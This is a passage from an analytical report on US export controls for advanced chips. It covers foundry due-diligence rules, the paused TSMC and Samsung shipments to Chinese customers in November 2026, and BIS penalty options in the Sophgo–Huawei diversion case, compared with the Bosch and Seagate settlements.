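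So the front company probably still faces a barrier. A foundry should assume it needs a licence for this order, and check the amended export regulations before treating any destination as exempt.

A worldwide licence requirement is more useful than the other rules that would stop these orders, because it applies even when the foundry has been deceived about who owns the front company. Under those other rules, the foundry needs a licence if the front company's ultimate parent is Chinese, wherever the company is based. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security kept a presumption of denial for such companies outside China, even though it began to consider some exports to China case by case. The foundry also needs a licence if it knows that Huawei is involved, and the front company needs one before it sends the dies on to China. The first two rules work only if the foundry finds out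 who is behind the order, and the third depends on the front company obeying the law after it has the dies.

### Three orders under the current rules

The table applies the rules in force in early December 2026 to three invented orders. None of the designers has approved status.

| Order | Can the designer's data sheet clear it? | Can a packaging attestation clear it? | Does the foundry need a licence? |
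|---|---|---|---|
| A phone chip for a Chinese designer | No, because the designer is Chinese | No longer | Yes |
| A small processor for a Singapore start-up with a hidden Chinese backer | Only if BIS approves the start-up | No longer | Yes |
| A large AI processor with HBM for a German start-up | Yes, while the start-up is authorized | No, because it has too many transistors | Not while the start-up is authorized |

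Suppose TSMC makes a Chinese phone chip that measures 110 square millimetres, on a 5-nanometre process with 170 million transistors per square millimetre. The chip has at most about 19 billion transistors. Before 19 November, TSMC could have packaged it in Taiwan, attested to the transistor count and shipped it to China without a licence. Now TSMC has to presume that it is a data-centre AI chip. If its AI unit performs 50 trillion 8-bit operations a second, its TPP is about 400, a quarter of the lowest figure at which either 3A090.a or 3A090.b applies. TSMC can't overcome the presumption by showing that the TPP is this low.

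TSMC therefore has to apply for a licence and show BIS what the chip is for. The designer could avoid the wait by moving to a 28-nanometre process, but the chip would be too large and use too much power for a modern phone. The designer could also try to get capacity at SMIC.

The Singapore start-up's hidden backer makes no difference to the first decision, because the designer's location alone rules out both attestations. This improves on the January 2025 rule, under which the start-up could have kept its package below 30 billion transistors, had an approved packaging house attest to the count, and received its chips without any US official checking who owned it.

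The foundry must now apply for a licence, so the start-up has to explain its owners and customers to BIS. US officials may have intelligence about the backer that a foundry could not get. Singapore may also help them, since The Straits Times reported its prime minister as saying that the country could facilitate US checks on how AI chips are used. If the start-up discloses a Chinese parent, BIS will probably refuse. If it conceals one, it may still get a licence, but only by deceiving a government as well as a foundry.

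The backer could instead set up the company in a country that BIS trusts more.

The German start-up's processor has about 70 billion transistors (500 square millimetres at 140 million per square millimetre), so the foundry can't use a packaging attestation. But Germany is eligible for authorized status. If the start-up meets the conditions, the foundry completes the vetting form, accepts the start-up's data sheet and ships without a licence. The data sheet may even state that the chip falls under 3A090.a, because BIS does not require a licence to send such a chip to a genuine German company.

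This will become harder at the end of the year. If the start-up applies for approval on 31 December 2026, its authorized status lasts until 29 June 2027. Wafers ordered in early March would be finished around early June, leaving about four weeks for packaging and delivery. If the start-up had to order new wafers because of a design fault, it would probably miss the June date. Unless BIS had approved the start-up by then, the foundry would have to apply for a licence under the worldwide requirement that 이진경 describes.

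A smaller chip would avoid the problem. A 100-square-millimetre chip made on the same process would have about 14 billion transistors, and TSMC or an approved packaging house could attest to that number indefinitely.

If the German start-up were secretly working for a Chinese firm, its paperwork would look the same. The November rule would not have stopped it, since its declared location and parent are acceptable. The year-end deadline is more likely to expose it, because US officials will examine its owners when it applies for approval. Until then it could receive dies for up to 180 days, or about half a million dies at Sophgo's average rate, assuming that rate was two million over two years. The foundry's own checks on ownership, funding and final buyers therefore matter most for customers in allied countries, where BIS's rules do the least to stop front companies.

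### The paused shipments and their cost

The Financial Times reported on 19 November that TSMC and Samsung had told Chinese customers they would stop delivering certain processors while they applied for US licences. *美 수출통제 강화에 삼성·TSMC, 중국행 첨단 칩 일부 출하 중단* (박, 2026), which relayed the report, lists among Samsung's Chinese customers ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and Kunlun, the AI chip business of the internet company Baidu. Samsung had not stopped all chip deliveries to these customers, and the size of the halt was unconfirmed.

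For TSMC, the Financial Times mentioned processors for the phone makers Xiaomi, Oppo and Vivo, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *英媒：台积电与三星公司因美国限制暂停部分对华供货* (2026). Not all their phones are necessarily at risk, because the presumption depends on who designed the chip. A Chinese phone with a Qualcomm or MediaTek processor should be largely unaffected, as both companies are approved designers. Chips that a phone maker designs itself are much more exposed.

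Faisal cites a Nikkei Asia report that TSMC had also put shipments to several non-Chinese designers on hold while it reviewed whether they complied. These designers could be in the five added countries, or elsewhere if TSMC wanted to recheck their ownership. The effect within the five countries varies. The Malaysian chip designer SkyeChip, for example, expects no material impact, according to Design & Reuse's *SkyeChip sees no material impact from new US chip export restrictions*.

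Companies had only three days between the rule's release and its effective date, which made the disruption worse. Existing data centres got 90 days to obtain the licences they now need, but Morrison Foerster describes only a conditional 30-day grace period for shipments already on their way. A wafer spends about three months in the factory, so many of the affected chips must have been partly finished when the rule took effect. BIS could have reduced the disruption by letting foundries complete orders for small chips they had already cleared, with little risk of supplying a large AI project.

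The main argument for accepting the burden is that several Chinese AI chip companies were still using TSMC and Samsung when the rule arrived, according to Caixin's *美国新规收紧中国芯片企业海外代工渠道 影响何如？* (2026). An efficient design can reach the 3A090.a performance limits with fewer than 30 billion transistors, and many small chips can work together in a data centre. Some of these companies' chips may have been harmless, but a low transistor count could not establish that. The packaging attestations could not detect either problem, even if the packaging house counted honestly, whereas a licence officer can ask about performance, buyers and quantities together.

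Opponents can point to the much larger number of ordinary chips that foundries make at 16 nanometres and below. InternetUA's *TSMC призупинила постачання чипів через нові обмеження США* (2026), citing Nikkei Asia, reports that manufacturers still use the 14- and 16-nanometre processes widely for car electronics and consumer devices. A low transistor count or a lack of HBM no longer guarantees that these chips can ship. The rule may also help the Chinese industry it is meant to hold back. Caixin expected Chinese chip factories and equipment makers to benefit, and every designer that moves to SMIC brings it revenue and experience. But in the short term, those designers would compete with Huawei for SMIC's capacity.

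How much the rule hurts companies will depend largely on how quickly BIS handles licences. An industry source quoted by 박 thought the US government would probably license chips for consumer phones but warned that the delay could seriously disrupt production. A phone maker that waits two months for a processor may miss the phone's launch, even if BIS eventually approves the application.

Caixin reported in the same week that the United States had received applications to export 3.4 million chips of other kinds to Chinese companies and had approved only 879,000, about a quarter. Officials may be more willing to approve phone and car chips, since these pose much less risk. BIS could also speed up these licences by issuing one for a chip's whole production run, with a fixed quantity and a named packaging house, so that the foundry would not have to apply for each shipment.

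## Investigating and penalising a diversion

When a laboratory finds a foundry's die inside a restricted firm's processor, the foundry has to stop supplying the customer and decide what to tell BIS. After TechInsights identified TSMC's die in an Ascend processor in October 2024, TSMC notified the Commerce Department and stopped supplying Sophgo, as GZERO Media (2024) reported. BIS put Sophgo on the Entity List within three months, but a penalty for TSMC was still "potential" in August 2026.

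### From discovery to charges

A foundry that keeps shipping after such a discovery commits a separate offence. The U.S. Code's *Penalties* section prohibits anyone from selling, storing, transporting or servicing controlled goods without authorization if they know that a violation has occurred or is about to occur. The foundry therefore has to hold the customer's unfinished wafers as well, and should ask any packaging house to hold the dies it has already received.

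Companies can choose whether to report their own violations to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), but its penalty guidelines treat a deliberate decision not to disclose a significant violation as an aggravating factor. Voluntary disclosure halves the upper limit of the starting penalty. To qualify for this reduction, a company must generally tell BIS before US officials have learned the same facts from someone else and started an inquiry.

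BIS can stop further shipments before it finishes an investigation. In November 2024 the Commerce Department sent TSMC a letter ordering it to stop shipping chips to China that were made at 7 nanometres or below and could be used for AI. The order covered all Chinese customers because officials could not yet know whether Sophgo was the only front company.

BIS can demand records, subpoena witnesses and inspect or seize goods. It can also run undercover operations and set up companies for them, so its agents could in principle pose as a design house to see whether a foundry asks the right questions. Abroad, BIS can investigate only as far as "applicable law" allows. It needs Taiwan's help to search an office there, although TSMC has a strong reason to hand over documents because it does business in the United States.

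BIS may then close the case, send a warning letter, seek a civil penalty, restrict the company's exports or refer the matter to the Justice Department. It can also require training and audits. A civil case typically starts with a "proposed charging letter", which lists the alleged violations and gives the company 30 days to respond, according to Reuters' *TSMC could face $1 billion or more fine from US probe*. If the two sides don't settle, an administrative law judge hears the case. BIS may then add charges, and the penalty will usually be higher, according to the guidelines.

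Listing a front company is much quicker. BIS needs only reasonable cause and does not have to hold a hearing first. Sophgo had denied any business relationship with Huawei, but the Commerce Department still included it among the 16 Chinese companies it restricted in January 2025 (Taipei Times, 2025).

### What BIS has to prove against a foundry

A foundry can owe a civil penalty without knowing that it broke the law. The statute forbids any conduct contrary to the export regulations and does not mention the company's state of mind. If a foundry ships a controlled die to China without a licence because it believed a false description, it has still violated the regulations.

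Some of the regulations, including the Huawei rule, do contain a knowledge requirement. To use the Huawei rule against TSMC, BIS would have to show that TSMC knew Huawei was involved, or was aware of a high probability that it was. The AI chip controls are easier to use because a sufficiently powerful chip for a Chinese customer needed a licence, whoever the final user was. Lennart Heim, a researcher at the think tank RAND, told Reuters that TSMC should not have made this design for a company headquartered in China, because the design was for AI.

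However, the AI chip controls may not cover every wafer. The House Select Committee on China dates the diversion to 2023 and 2024, and until November 2023 the controls covered a chip only if it exceeded limits on both data exchange and processing power. For the earliest shipments, BIS would have to show that the die exceeded both limits.

BIS's task would be simpler for an order placed today because the Foundry Due Diligence Rule lets it presume that an advanced die is a controlled AI chip. If the foundry has no valid data sheet or attestation and the destination requires a licence, BIS can prove the violation largely from paperwork, without reconstructing the chip's speed. Morales reports that, since November 2026, foundries can no longer assume a chip's performance from the customer's specifications. A foundry that accepts an unvetted customer's figures would have little defence.

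Criminal liability is much harder to establish, because prosecutors must show that a person or company acted wilfully, which in practice means knowing that the conduct was unlawful. No public evidence shows that anyone at TSMC knew the dies were for Huawei. The maximum criminal fine is $1 million per violation, and individuals face up to 20 years in prison. A convicted company also forfeits the gross proceeds of the violation and can lose its eligibility to export for up to ten years. For an order the size of Sophgo's, the forfeiture could far exceed the fine.

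The case against a front company is simpler, because the company knows who the real customer is. The law prohibits causing someone else's violation, acting with intent to evade the controls, and making false statements that reach US officials "indirectly through any other person". If a design house lies on the vetting form and the foundry passes the form to BIS, the lie is itself an offence.

### How $500 million of wafers becomes a $1 billion penalty

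The statute sets the maximum civil penalty for each violation at $300,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Penalties* gives the $300,000 figure as $374,474 after adjustment for inflation. Twice the value is the higher figure for any transaction worth more than about $187,000, roughly the price of a box of 25 wafers at $7,500 each.

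At SemiAnalysis's estimate of $500 million for Sophgo's wafers, the maximum if every shipment broke the rules is

2 × $500 million = $1 billion

Reuters's sources explained their figure of "$1 billion or more" in the same way. The maximum is the same whether the order is split into a hundred shipments or a thousand, as long as each is large enough for the doubling to apply. But it is only as reliable as the estimate of the order's value, and it falls if some shipments were legal. If BIS could not prove its case for a quarter of the wafers, for example, the maximum would be $750 million.

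BIS usually starts below the maximum penalty. Its guidelines set a base penalty according to whether the company disclosed the violation and whether the case is "egregious", meaning particularly serious. The table applies the guidelines to $500 million of sales.

| | Not egregious | Egregious |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary disclosure | Up to $250 million | Up to $500 million |
| No voluntary disclosure | Up to $500 million | Up to $1 billion |

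BIS can set the starting penalty at $1 billion only if it decides that the case was egregious and that TSMC did not disclose it voluntarily. Neither is clear from public information. TSMC notified the Commerce Department, but only after an outside laboratory had found the die. If US officials already knew and had begun to investigate, the notice came too late to count as voluntary disclosure.

Whether the case is egregious depends mainly on recklessness, awareness and harm. The harm was large, because most of Huawei's AI processors used the dies for about two years. Under the guidelines, awareness depends on whether a company taking reasonable care should have known from readily available information. The size of the order and the design of the die count against TSMC, but Sophgo was a real chip designer and was not on the Entity List, which counts in TSMC's favour. BIS can then raise or lower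 the base penalty for factors such as cooperation and the quality of the company's compliance programme, but the penalty cannot exceed the statutory maximum.

### Where the TSMC case stands

Reuters reported the investigation and the possible penalty in April 2025. TSMC said at the time that it was cooperating and had not supplied Huawei since mid-September 2020. In August 2026, the House Select Committee on China still described a "potential $1 billion penalty". As of early December 2026, neither BIS nor TSMC appears to have announced a charge or a settlement.

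BIS can negotiate for months before it publishes anything, so its silence does not mean that it has dropped the case. Officials do sometimes discuss open cases. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice* (2026) updated the public on the investigation of the Singapore company Megaspeed in November, after a week of heavy attention.

BIS generally has five years to bring a civil penalty case, so claims over the 2023 shipments would start to expire in 2028. A company under investigation can agree to pause this deadline, and under the guidelines BIS counts such an agreement in the company's favour.

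### The Bosch settlement

The most useful recent comparison is the case of Bosch, a German engineering company that sold sensors and car software to Huawei. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Order Relating to Robert Bosch GmbH* (2026) lists 109 violations worth $72,369,361. The first took place on 16 September 2020, two days after the grace period for supplying Huawei ended, and the last in September 2024. Bosch agreed in June 2026 to pay $36,184,680.

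Bosch knew that its customer was Huawei but misunderstood the law. In August 2020 a compliance employee in Germany advised that the new Huawei rule did not affect the company's sensors because they had too little American content. The employee had confused this rule, which depends on the technology, software and machines used to make a product, with another that depends on the product's American content. A packaging contractor warned Bosch a week later, and at least two other suppliers raised the issue over the next three years. When Bosch's American compliance staff asked for details, a senior manager replied that the team was too busy with the chip shortage. For most of this time, Bosch had more than 400,000 employees but only one person in its American compliance team who worked mainly on US export controls.

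The Reuters journalist Karen Freifeld reported that Bosch called the violations "unintentional". That did not protect it from a civil penalty, because BIS had to prove only that Bosch knew Huawei was the customer, not that it knew the sales were illegal. That knowledge would have mattered in a criminal case, but the Justice Department declined to prosecute. Its *National Security Division Announces First Declination Under the Department-wide Corporate Enforcement Policy* attributes the decision to Bosch's prompt disclosure, cooperation and reforms, and to the absence of aggravating circumstances. Bosch also had to give up its $11.4 million profit. The two agencies credited part of each payment against the other, and in total Bosch paid about three times what it had earned.

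Bosch's penalty was half the value of the sales, the maximum for a disclosed case that is not egregious. Holland & Knight (2026) noted that Bosch's disclosure and cooperation had earned it a 50% reduction. In 2023 BIS had fined the disk-drive maker Seagate at a lower rate, $300 million for more than $1.1 billion in sales to Huawei.

| | Bosch | Seagate | TSMC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goods | Sensors and car software | Disk drives | AI processor dies |
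| Customer named on the order | Huawei | Huawei | Sophgo |
| Value of sales | $72 million | Over $1.1 billion | About $500 million (estimate) |
| Penalty | $36 million | $300 million | None announced |
| Penalty as a share of sales | 50% | About 27% | Not known |
| The same share of $500 million | $250 million | $136 million | Not applicable |

These cases show that BIS will punish a foreign company for foreign-made goods and will accept far less than the maximum penalty. They are a poor basis for predicting TSMC's penalty. TSMC's case is more harmful, because Bosch's sensors were ordinary consumer parts. But Bosch seems to have been more aware of the problem, since it sold openly to Huawei and ignored repeated warnings, while TSMC's customer was apparently lying to it. BIS may have evidence about what TSMC's staff suspected that would change this comparison.

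### Whom a penalty deters

A fine has to exceed what a company expects to gain from ignoring the rules. TSMC's operating margin was about 45% in 2024, so it may have earned around $225 million on Sophgo's wafers. A penalty at Bosch's rate would be only slightly larger. A company that cared only about money would then accept the next suspicious order unless it thought the chance of a fine was above 90%. With a $1 billion penalty, a chance of about 23% would make the order unprofitable.

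Even a $1 billion penalty is only about four days of TSMC's 2024 revenue. The company has more to fear from losing access to American machines, software and customers. BIS can issue a denial order, which bars a company from any transaction covered by US export rules and bars others from taking part in one with it. A full order against TSMC is barely credible, because it would also cut off Nvidia, Apple and most other American chip designers. TSMC had promised a further $100 billion of investment in the United States a month before Reuters reported the investigation, and the United States and Taiwan were renegotiating trade at the time.

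The guidelines give BIS more practical choices, such as limiting a denial order to certain goods, destinations or customers, or suspending it while the company meets conditions. Outside audits of how TSMC vets large customers would do more to prevent another diversion than a somewhat larger fine. Washington also has leverage over TSMC's Chinese operations. Daily Sabah's *US ups chip curbs, to limit TSMC's equipment shipments to China* reported that Washington had revoked the status that let TSMC's Nanjing factory receive American equipment without individual licences. The revocation was part of a wider withdrawal of such privileges, not a punishment for the Sophgo orders.

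The investigation may already have made TSMC more careful. The House Select Committee on China wrote that TSMC had cut ties with other firms over similar concerns. According to the Bosch order, a chip manufacturer cited Seagate's fine in 2023 when it refused to let Bosch put its parts in products for Huawei. The fine did not deter Bosch, which was breaking the rules. The managing director of its sensor subsidiary responded to the refusal by judging the manufacturer an unsuitable supplier.

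Front companies are much harder to deter. Sophgo had a real business to lose, and its listing cut it off from foundries that use American tools. A company created only to place orders has no such business, and its owners can dissolve it once the dies arrive. American prosecutors can charge the people involved, but have little chance of arresting anyone who stays in China. Huawei has even less to fear from another listing, because it has been on the Entity List since 2019. Most of the deterrence therefore has to come from penalising the foundry and any individuals within reach of a cooperating government.

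### The delay and BIS's capacity

Outsiders could see the diversion only after Huawei had put the dies into products, when a fine could no longer get them back. If Sophgo received two million dies over two years, finding the diversion six months earlier would have kept about 500,000 of them from Huawei, enough for roughly 190,000 Ascend 910Cs after packaging losses.

A private laboratory, rather than BIS, found the die. BIS is a small agency that covers everything from machine tools to software. Its budget was about $191 million in fiscal year 2025, less than half of what Huawei is thought to have spent on the wafers. In 2024 it had a single export control officer for Southeast Asia and Australia, a region where a front company could easily register. The House Select Committee on China welcomed BIS's plans to expand enforcement in August 2026, but new investigators take time to train, and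 chip cases need people who can read both die photographs and company accounts.

Buying and opening a sample of each new Chinese AI processor would cost BIS very little compared with the investigations it might start.

The slow pace after discovery is less unusual. Bosch settled about 21 months after its last illegal sale, even though it had come forward and admitted what it did. A disputed case worth seven times as much could reasonably take longer. Still, Huawei was expected to use up its TSMC dies during 2026, so any penalty will probably come after it has used them all.

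### Taiwanese and South Korean law

Local law matters because American agents cannot search premises or arrest people in Taiwan on their own authority. Taiwan's Foreign Trade Act requires a permit to export strategic high-tech goods, and in June 2025 the government added Huawei and SMIC to its list of restricted buyers. The Sophgo orders had already ended by then, and checking Sophgo's name against the list would not have flagged it anyway.

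The penalties were also light. As the act stood in 2025, exporters risked prison mainly for unlicensed shipments to a short list of restricted destinations. For other unlicensed exports, the maximum fine was NT$3 million, or about $100,000. The government could suspend a company's right to trade, but it was very unlikely to do that to TSMC. In October 2026, Taiwan was reportedly planning to criminalise exports like those to Huawei.

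Such a law would probably change little for TSMC, which already faces much larger penalties in the United States, but it could matter a great deal to someone who runs a front company in Taiwan. Taiwan is an attractive place to register one because its design houses can qualify for authorized status under the US rules. A director who lives there could not escape punishment by dissolving the company. Prosecutors would still have to prove what the director knew, so the foundry's records of what the customer said would be important evidence.

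South Korea also requires permits for strategic goods and can imprison exporters who ship without one. But its control list largely follows international agreements, which do not include the US category for AI chips, and the country does not appear to have an equivalent of the US presumption for foundries. Samsung's foundry business is therefore constrained mainly by US rules. In its January 2025 measures, the US called on both Samsung and TSMC to examine customers more closely, and a US rule led both companies to pause shipments in November 2026, as Faisal reported. If a front company deceived Samsung, BIS could penalise Samsung in the same way as TSMC, but Korean prosecutors could act only if the export or the deception also broke Korean law.
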